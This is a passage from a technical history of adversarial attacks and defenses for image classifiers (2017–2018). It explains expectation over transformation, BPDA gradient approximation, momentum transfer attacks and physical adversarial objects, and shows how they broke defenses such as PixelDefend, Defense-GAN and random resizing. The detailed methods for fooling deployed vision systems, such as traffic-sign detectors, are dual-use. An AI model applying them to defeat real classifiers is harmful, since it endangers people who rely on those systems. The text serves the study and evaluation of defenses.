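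Mosbach and colleagues first searched for the best step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. The table compares PGD at its usual settings with their strongest version, which used 200 steps and 10,000 starts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starts on the other datasets. "Mixed" means half clean and half adversarial images. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere.

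| Dataset | Training | Clean | Usual PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Mixed | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | Mixed with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
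| Tiny ImageNet | Mixed | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mixed with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial images only, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The two low-compute methods gave almost no protection. Adding ALP to training on a mix of clean and adversarial images raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 to 4.1 points, but on Tiny ImageNet, dropping the clean images helped more than adding ALP. When training there used only adversarial images, ALP raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not determine whether even the remaining gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that still hindered the attack.

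Their plots of that surface show many local maxima around the test images. For individual MNIST digits, they attacked a network trained with clean logit pairing from 10,000 random starts and recorded each final loss. A loss above −ln(0.1) (about 2.3) guarantees an error, because the correct digit then has a probability below 10% and at least one other digit must have a higher one. For some digits, only a few starts reached that level. In contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that nearly every start ended at a similar loss on their own networks.

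Adversarial training eventually worked on ImageNet without logit pairing, though against smaller changes to the images. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's analysis averaged 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget Kannan and colleagues had used.

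## Randomized defenses and attacks that average over the randomness, 2017 to 2018

An attack usually computes its change for one exact image, so a classifier that sees a slightly shifted or resized version may still give the right label. In 2017, some researchers saw this as a reason not to worry about adversarial examples in the physical world. Others used this effect to build defenses that randomly changed each image or the network. Attackers responded by looking for changes that work on average over all the versions the classifier might see.

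### Stop signs and a turtle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that existing attacks posed little threat to self-driving cars. They altered pictures of stop signs with three known attacks, printed them and photographed the prints. At 0.5 meters, the object detector YOLO found the sign in 65% of photographs of unaltered prints and 29% of photographs of prints altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 meters, the figures were 28% and 27%. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. In one drive, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognized it in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over the frames would have stopped.

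The comparison at 1.5 meters is weak evidence, because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too. Greater distance also did not always improve detection. FGSM signs made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier had coarser patterns, and their detection rate fell from 47% at 0.5 meters to 7% at 1.5 meters. All three attacks also computed their changes for a single view. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

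Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, constructed such examples the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), includes the changes of view in the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation, drawn at random from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. P(y*|t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class y* after the transformation. The second term penalizes the difference d between the altered and original images after t is applied to both. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a color space where pairs of colors the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

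The attacker can't usually compute the expectation exactly, but doesn't need to. An expectation is a weighted average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random transformations t₁ to t_k give an estimate:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'}\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{x'}\log P(y^*\mid t_i(x'))$$

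Suppose a classifier first moves each image to one of three equally likely positions. For one pixel, the gradient is 5 in the first position and −1 in the other two. The average is 1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. A single draw gives the wrong sign two times out of three. The average of ten draws gives the wrong sign about 10% of the time, and the average of 100 draws almost never does. The attacker also makes new draws at every step, so an error in one step tends to disappear over many steps.

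Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with random rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness. Under these transformations, Inception v3 classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time. It classified the adversarial versions correctly 0.9% of the time and gave them the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time.

For solid objects, the attacker controls the texture, and the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. In a given pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of the texture's pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can still compute the gradient. To prepare for 3D printing, Athalye and colleagues added random lighting, camera noise and color errors from printing. They printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target label and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. Inception v3 labeled it a rifle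 in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in 2. It labeled a baseball with "espresso" as its target correctly in 10 photographs, as espresso in 59, and as something else in 31. The classifier had recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time.

Covering a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the image, and some of the changes were noticeable. EOT also can't succeed against every kind of randomness. For example, replacing each pixel with a completely random value removes the attacker's change, but it also destroys the picture.

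The turtle fooled a classifier, while Lu and colleagues had mainly studied a detector, which also has to find the object in the scene. In December, three of them reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that they had fooled YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but that the changes had to be large.

### Random resizing and padding

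Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defense that requires no training. For a network that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, it

1. resizes the image to r × r pixels, with r chosen at random from 299 to 330;
2. places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 square and fills the rest with zeros;
3. passes the square to the unchanged network.

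An image of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 1,089 for the smallest size, 4 for the largest, and 12,528 patterns in total. With the random layers, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the images that all the tested networks had originally classified correctly.

They tested three kinds of attacker. The "vanilla" attacker doesn't know about the random layers and attacks the original network. The "single-pattern" attacker knows about them and computes the attack for one fixed pattern, with the image in the center. The "ensemble-pattern" attacker looks for one change that fools the network under 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions each. The table gives the accuracy of the randomized Inception v3. FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 10 levels out of 255, while the other two attacks minimized the size of the change needed to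 fool the network.

| Attacker | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Single-pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Ensemble-pattern | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

The high figures for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack are probably due more to the attacks' settings than to the defense. A minimal adversarial example is just past the decision boundary, so a slight shift can move it back across. None of the three attacks combined many steps with a perturbation budget large enough to leave a margin beyond the boundary.

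Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but they called this "computationally impossible" and said the search might not converge. EOT avoids the problem by sampling a few patterns at each step. Computing one exact gradient over all the patterns takes about as much computation as 1,250 steps with ten random patterns each, and the attacker makes far more progress with the rougher steps. Drawing new patterns at each step also keeps the adversarial example from depending on a particular set. In their 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues found that the ensemble-pattern attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns. Using EOT with a budget of ε = 0.031, they reduced the accuracy of the randomized Inception v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

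A randomized classifier can label the same image differently on different runs, so the attacker needs a definition of success. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in 10 out of 10 runs. An example that fools the classifier 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing this test, and one that works 99% of the time has a 90% chance. Even by this strict standard, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

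They also objected in general to arguments that an attack takes too much computation. They wrote that one defense is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Other defenders put the randomness inside the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy can often do better by choosing moves at random. Their defense drops some of each layer's outputs, called activations, at random, and mostly drops the small ones. If h_j is the j-th activation in a layer, the method draws r times, with replacement, from the probabilities

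$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|}$$

Stochastic activation pruning sets every activation it never draws to zero. It divides each of the others by its chance of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, where r is the number of draws and p_j is the activation's chance of being picked on each draw, which is proportional to its magnitude. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the chances of being drawn at least once are 94%, 66% and 27%. If the smallest is kept, it becomes 1/0.271, or about 3.7, so its average value, counting the times it is set to zero, is still 1. Because large activations are usually kept, the method works on a network that is already trained.

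Dhillon and colleagues tested the pruning defense mainly with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and they already averaged the gradient over 100 random prunings. They also ran a short iterative attack that took steps of one brightness level and averaged ten gradients per step. The table gives accuracy under the iterative attack at different perturbation limits.

| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | No attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
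|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Pruned network | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned | Undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

An attacker who ignored the pruning did much more damage than one who attacked the pruned network directly, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the direct attack being noisy and needing a lot of computation, and still concluded that pruning made the network more robust. They tested dropout and several kinds of random noise in the same way, and couldn't explain why these gave no such protection.

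Athalye and colleagues wrote that the defense had faced only one-step attacks. It had also faced an iterative attack, though one with only four steps, which is very few. Their own attack took many steps and summed the gradients of ten random prunings at each one. They also had to fix a numerical fault. A tiny activation has almost no chance of being drawn, so the defense divides by a number close to zero, and the gradient can become enormous. After the fix, they reported accuracies of 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if all 10 runs gave a wrong label, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

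Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the 2018 attack had not broken the original defense, because Carlini's copy of the defense left out a step. The original method averages the network's outputs over many random prunings before it chooses a label. Without this step, the copy needed twice as many draws per layer to keep its clean accuracy of about 83%, so it dropped fewer activations. When they restored the averaging and the original number of draws, the 2018 attack no longer worked, producing the attacker's target label less than half the time at ε = 0.031 even after more than 10,000 steps.

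Examples made on the undefended network worked better, producing the chosen label 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini combined the two approaches. At each step, they passed the image through the pruned network but computed the gradient as if no activation had been dropped. This works because pruning is designed to leave the network's behavior nearly unchanged, so the original network's gradient still points in a useful direction. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, confirming the 2018 conclusion, which averaged gradients had not been enough to establish.

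Later defenses that add noise have also been vulnerable to attacks that average over it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, retested parametric noise injection, a 2019 method that learns how much noise to add during adversarial training. The method had shown none of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, adding noise to the weights raised a network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Random noise can still be used to prove robustness, as in randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

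### The NIPS 2017 competition

Random resizing and padding had done very well in the NIPS 2017 contest, before any of these white-box attacks appeared. Kurakin and colleagues describe the contest, which had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and every defense on the results. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a maximum pixel change of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels and allowed each program 500 seconds. Attackers could not see or query the submitted defenses. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

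Xie and colleagues added their random layers to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr's group had released, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image. Their entry placed second, with an average accuracy of 92.4%. The same network without the random layers scored 77.3% and placed 56th.

A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks with a method that it describes in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). Since the attackers couldn't see the defenses, they needed examples that transfer. Iterative examples transfer poorly, as Kurakin had found, and Dong and colleagues thought that this was because iterative attacks follow irregularities of one network that other networks don't share. They therefore kept a running total g of past gradients:

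$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The division puts every gradient on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the past total to keep. They used μ = 1, which adds up all the scaled gradients so far. If the scaled gradient for one pixel alternates between 3 and −1, the basic iterative method moves the pixel up and down without progress. The momentum attack follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 5 and 4. These are all positive, so it raises the pixel every time.

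The table gives the percentage of images misclassified when Dong and colleagues made the examples on Inception v3, with a budget of 16 levels.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 4.8 |
| Basic iterative | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| Momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 7.8 |

Momentum more than doubled the iterative attack's transfer to the two undefended networks, but barely affected its transfer to the ensemble-trained one. Dong and colleagues therefore attacked several networks together by averaging their logits. With six source networks, the momentum attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3% of images, compared with 9.9% for the basic iterative method. Their winning untargeted entry attacked eight networks at once, including the public ensemble-trained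 ones, and caused errors in 78.2% of cases across all the defenses. Their targeted entry produced the chosen label in 40.2% of cases.

Xie's defense could place second under these rules and still fail completely in a white-box test because the contest attackers had to guess what they were attacking. Many could compute gradients for the public network underneath, but they didn't know that an entry would resize and pad the images first, which Xie called the vanilla setting. They also had only five seconds per image. Athalye and colleagues knew the range of sizes and positions, could sample from it, and could take as many steps as they needed. Their 0.0% accuracy result applies to the randomized Inception v3, not to the contest entry, but the ensemble training used in that entry had also offered little resistance to white-box iterative attacks.

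The scoring also favored defenses that stopped most attacks over those that stopped the strongest attack. The ensemble-trained network without random layers averaged 77.3% accuracy, but one attack reduced it to 1.9%. The worst attack on Xie's entry left it with 25.2%, so the random layers helped against attackers who didn't know about them. Sangxia Huang had already averaged gradients over random distortions of the image, as EOT does, to make adversarial examples transfer better. Huang's untargeted attack placed second and had the best worst-case result in its track, causing every defense to misclassify at least 34.1% of images.

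## Non-differentiable defenses and approximate gradients, 2017 to 2018

Averaging over random draws helps an attacker only if each draw gives a usable gradient. Several defenses from late 2017 and early 2018 changed the image with operations that have no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values or swapping patches, and some of their designers expected this to stop gradient-based attacks. In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues got around this by substituting the gradient of a similar but smooth function. They used this technique and two others to retest nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018.

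### Borrowing a gradient

Feature squeezing can round pixel values to three bits, which moves each value to the nearest multiple of 1/7. Both 0.47 and 0.471 become 3/7, or about 0.43. Because a slight change in the pixel doesn't change the output, the derivative of the rounding is zero. The exceptions are seven boundary values, such as 0.5, where the output jumps by 1/7 and has no derivative. By the chain rule, the gradient for the original pixel is the network's own gradient multiplied by the derivative of the rounding. The product is zero, so PGD's steps don't change the image.

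Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) treats the two directions of the computation differently. On the forward pass, which computes the output, the attacker runs the true defense. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in. Many defenses change the image only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x. The natural stand-in is then the identity function, which returns its input and has a derivative of 1. If f is the classifier and x̂ the current image, this gives

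$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

In other words, the attacker computes the network's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one.

Suppose the pixel is at 0.47, the attacker may change it by up to 0.05, and the network's gradient for its rounded value of 0.43 is 4. The true gradient is 4 × 0 = 0, but using the identity as the stand-in for rounding gives 4 × 1 = 4. PGD therefore raises the pixel, say by 0.02, to 0.49. This still rounds to 0.43, so if no other pixel has crossed a rounding boundary, the gradient is the same and the next step raises the pixel to 0.51, which rounds to 4/7, or about 0.57. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.04, but the network's input has changed by 0.14. The next gradient is computed at the new rounded image, and if it is negative, the attack moves the pixel back across the boundary.

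With a budget of 0.031, only about 43% of evenly spread pixel values are close enough to a boundary to cross it, but each one that crosses changes by more than four times the budget.

The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another, because it was optimizing against a model that differed from the real one. The 2017 attack on feature squeezing by He and colleagues had a similar weakness, because it computed its gradients at the unrounded image.

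BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Researchers who train networks with on-off units had used the identity function in the same way since at least 2013, calling it the "straight-through estimator". BPDA also works on operations that have a gradient, if the stand-in's gradient is more useful. For example, the 2020 attack on stochastic activation pruning computed gradients as if no activation had been dropped.

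### Three types of obfuscated gradients

Training can teach a network to mislead an attack, as it did with one-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defense's design makes unavoidable. They distinguish three types and match each with a technique:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. BPDA replaces them.
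- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense is random. Expectation over transformation averages them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a network many times and feeding each output into the next run. Reparameterization, a change of variables, can avoid the long computation.

The last type, vanishing or exploding gradients, follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step scales the gradient by about 10⁻⁴⁶ and a factor of 1.1 scales it by about 10⁴¹, neither of which an attacker can use.

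### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow's linear explanation had blamed adversarial examples on networks that respond too linearly to their inputs. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, a group that included Goodfellow, tried to break this linearity by changing the form in which the network receives each pixel. With l levels, the code for a pixel value x has l digits:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

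With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. The network learns a separate weight for each digit, so brightening a pixel can raise a score at one level and lower it at the next. Changing the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but changing it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1.

Ordinary PGD doesn't work on a discrete code. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack for such codes, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. They reported that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The 50.00% and 93.20% figures match those that Mądry and colleagues had obtained against the attack they used in training.

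In their experiments, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67%. This should have raised doubts, because an attacker without access to the defended network did more damage than one with full access.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding the positive numbers up to 1 recovers the code. (The paper rounds them down, which would turn the whole code into zeros and must be a mistake.) The derivative is 1 for the six levels below the pixel's value and 0 for the other four, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six digits.

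Athalye and colleagues tested the encoding with and without adversarial training at ε = 0.031. Without it, accuracy was 50% under LS-PGA and 0% under BPDA, or 1% under BPDA with half the budget. With adversarial training, they reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Mądry's network, which has no such encoding, kept 47%. They attributed the difference to training only against LS-PGA, a weak attack that does not prepare a network for stronger ones.

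### Transforming the image

Unlike Buckman and colleagues, who had not set out to hide gradients, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They wrote that an attacker can compute gradients through a smooth filter, and that if the transformation is random, the attacker has to fool a whole distribution of images. Of the five transformations they tested on ImageNet, three were simple: averaging the predictions for 30 random crops of the image, rounding pixel values to three bits, and JPEG compression.

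Total variation minimization, the fourth, keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image that agrees with them. If M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the rest, the new image z minimizes

$$\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The total variation TV adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. In its simplest form, a row with the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.50 has a total variation of 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.12, while a row of four 0.50s has none. Small adversarial changes add a lot of variation, so the minimization tends to remove them.

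Image quilting, the fifth, rebuilds the input from patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from ImageNet's training images. For each part of the input, the method finds the ten most similar patches, picks one at random, and joins it to its neighbors along the least visible seam. The result contains no pixels from the attacker's image, but that image still determines which patches count as similar, so the attacker can still influence the result.

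Retraining the network on transformed images made all five methods more effective. Guo and colleagues reported eliminating 60% of strong white-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They defined a white-box attacker as one who knows the defense strategy. In their experiments, however, the attacker never computed an attack through the transformation. In the most demanding test, which they called gray-box, the attacker had the retrained network but not the transformation. When the L2 norm of the perturbation was 6% of the image's, the networks that used cropping, total variation minimization or quilting kept between 31% and 50% accuracy under four attacks. Tramèr's ensemble-trained network kept 69% accuracy against FGSM but only 2% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the transformation from the attacker gave their defenses an advantage. They also noted that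 their defenses were at a disadvantage because, unlike ensemble training, they assumed no prior knowledge of the attacks.

Athalye and colleagues confirmed that the strongest of these defenses kept more than 60% accuracy against the original attacks when the L2 length of the change was 1% of the image's. They then averaged over random crops to attack cropping, and used BPDA with the identity function to attack rounding and JPEG compression. They combined averaging with BPDA to attack total variation minimization and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time. The change had a root-mean-square size of about 0.005, or little more than one brightness level out of 255.

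Guo and colleagues told Athalye's group that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process. Athalye's group reported this but didn't test it. A defender can keep the patch database secret and replace it, like a key. But an attacker could also collect a million patches, attack a copy of the defense, and hope that the examples transfer. Carlini and Wagner's examples had transferred to MagNet when they attacked it using their own autoencoders.

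### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie where the training data are improbable. To measure probability, they used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(X)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

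On CIFAR-10, attacked images had systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, but so did images with random noise, which hardly affected the classifier. An image with a low probability is therefore unusual, but it won't necessarily fool the network.

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a distance ε_defend of the input. On CIFAR-10, ε_defend was 16 levels out of 255, so a pixel value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. Finding the most probable image exactly is infeasible, so the method goes through the image row by row and sets each pixel value to the most probable one in its range, given the values already chosen. The classifier then labels the purified image. A graphics processor could purify 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second.

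With an attack budget of 8 levels, PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%. Accuracy reached 70% on a network trained on FGSM examples when PixelDefend left already probable images unchanged. These attacks used the classifier's weights but targeted the classifier without the purification.

Song and colleagues also tried attacking the purifier and classifier together. Purifying a 32 × 32 color image takes 3,072 successive choices, so a gradient through the whole process passes through an extremely deep network. The gradient vanished, and after ten hours the attack had produced 100 images, all identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find. They also expected difficulty because gradient descent worked badly on the PixelCNN's probabilities, and because the purifier and classifier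 had been trained separately, so one change was unlikely to fool both. They released their code and invited attacks.

BPDA lets the attacker avoid computing a gradient through the 3,072 choices. The attacker purifies the image normally, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies it to the input. Athalye and colleagues used this attack to reduce the accuracy of an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9% at ε = 0.031. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. The purifier could change each value by twice as much as the attacker could, so the original image was always within the range it could search. It still failed because it searches for a probable image, which may not be the original or have the same label.

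### Defense-GAN and reparameterization

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN) for the same purpose. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, while the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the generator's outputs should resemble clean images. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the output closest to it:

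$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

Defense-GAN runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random starting points and passes the resulting image, G(z*), to the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They expected the search to make white-box attacks difficult because an attacker would have to compute gradients through every step.

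They tried such attacks themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's fooled the most vulnerable model on 30% of images and the strongest on less than 5%, even though it could change the images by any amount. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the problem must be the gradients, since an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed.

Reparameterization removes the search from the gradient. Let g be the troublesome step, so that the defense computes f(g(x)). The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

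$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all } z$$

If the attacker considers only images of the form x = h(z), then f(g(x)) is simply f(h(z)), and g drops out. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself looks like the right choice of h. If an image is already an output of G, the closest output is that same image, and the search should return it unchanged. The attack therefore minimizes

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z))$$

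where x is now the original digit and ℓ is a loss that is low for misclassified images. The gradient passes through the generator only once. In 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit, the attack always found a misclassified output of the generator. The average L2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network.

When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. They had derived the attack by assuming that the search always finds the closest output. In practice, the search starts from random points, takes a limited number of steps, and can get stuck in one of many local minima. Instead of returning the attacker's image, it usually returns a different output nearby, which the classifier may label correctly. The search's inaccuracy therefore protected the defense. Athalye and colleagues estimated that with a perfect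 search, the defense's accuracy would have been 0%.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy (one passage of their appendix gives 50%). The largest change in a successful attack had an L2 distance of about 4.0, or 0.0051 in their units. That is more than the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so some of the altered digits may have been hard for people to read too. Ilyas and colleagues had independently proposed a nearly identical defense in December 2017 and found the same weakness. They added adversarial training to it, but Athalye and colleagues didn't test that version.

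### The tally for ICLR 2018

The retest covered the accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks but didn't prove it. It left out two defenses that had proofs, as well as Tramèr's ensemble training, which was presented as robust only to black-box attacks. The table gives the accuracy each defense retained under attack.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy |
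|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 9% |
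| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 | Vanishing | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | None | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of these as fully circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. The pruning result came from a faulty copy of the defense, but the corrected attack of 2020 confirmed it. The thermometer encoding figure is for the encoding alone; accuracy was 30% when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. The two defenses whose claims survived both used adversarial training. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, another machine-learning conference.

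### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defense may be obfuscating its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can adjust its direction, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change succeed on fewer than 100% of images.
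4. Random sampling, for example of 100,000 points within the budget, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Several of the defenses had shown such signs in their designers' own experiments. Transferred adversarial examples had fooled models with thermometer encoding more often than the white-box attack did, and attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation had failed against Defense-GAN and the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

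Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case. Other researchers began to use the signs as a checklist, and Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that took the absence of all five as evidence that a defense did not obfuscate gradients. In 2022 they showed that this inference was wrong, using a defense called parametric noise injection. It passed the checklist but lost its advantage once the attacker averaged gradients over its noise. They found the same pattern in a transformer, whereas most earlier tests had used convolutional networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, adding noise to the transformer's weights raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 27.2% to 31.1%, but averaging five gradients per step reduced it to 25.9%. They recommended adding an averaged attack to the checklist, and cautioned that even this might miss some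 cases.

### Two defenses from CVPR 2018

The computer-vision conference CVPR accepted two more defenses for 2018. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, relied on the observation that classifiers tolerate a little natural noise. Their method replaces 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, each with a random pixel from a small window around it. It avoids the areas that seem to contain the object, where a replacement could do the most harm. Because the true class is unknown, it locates the object by averaging the regions that support the network's five most likely classes, giving more weight to the likelier classes.

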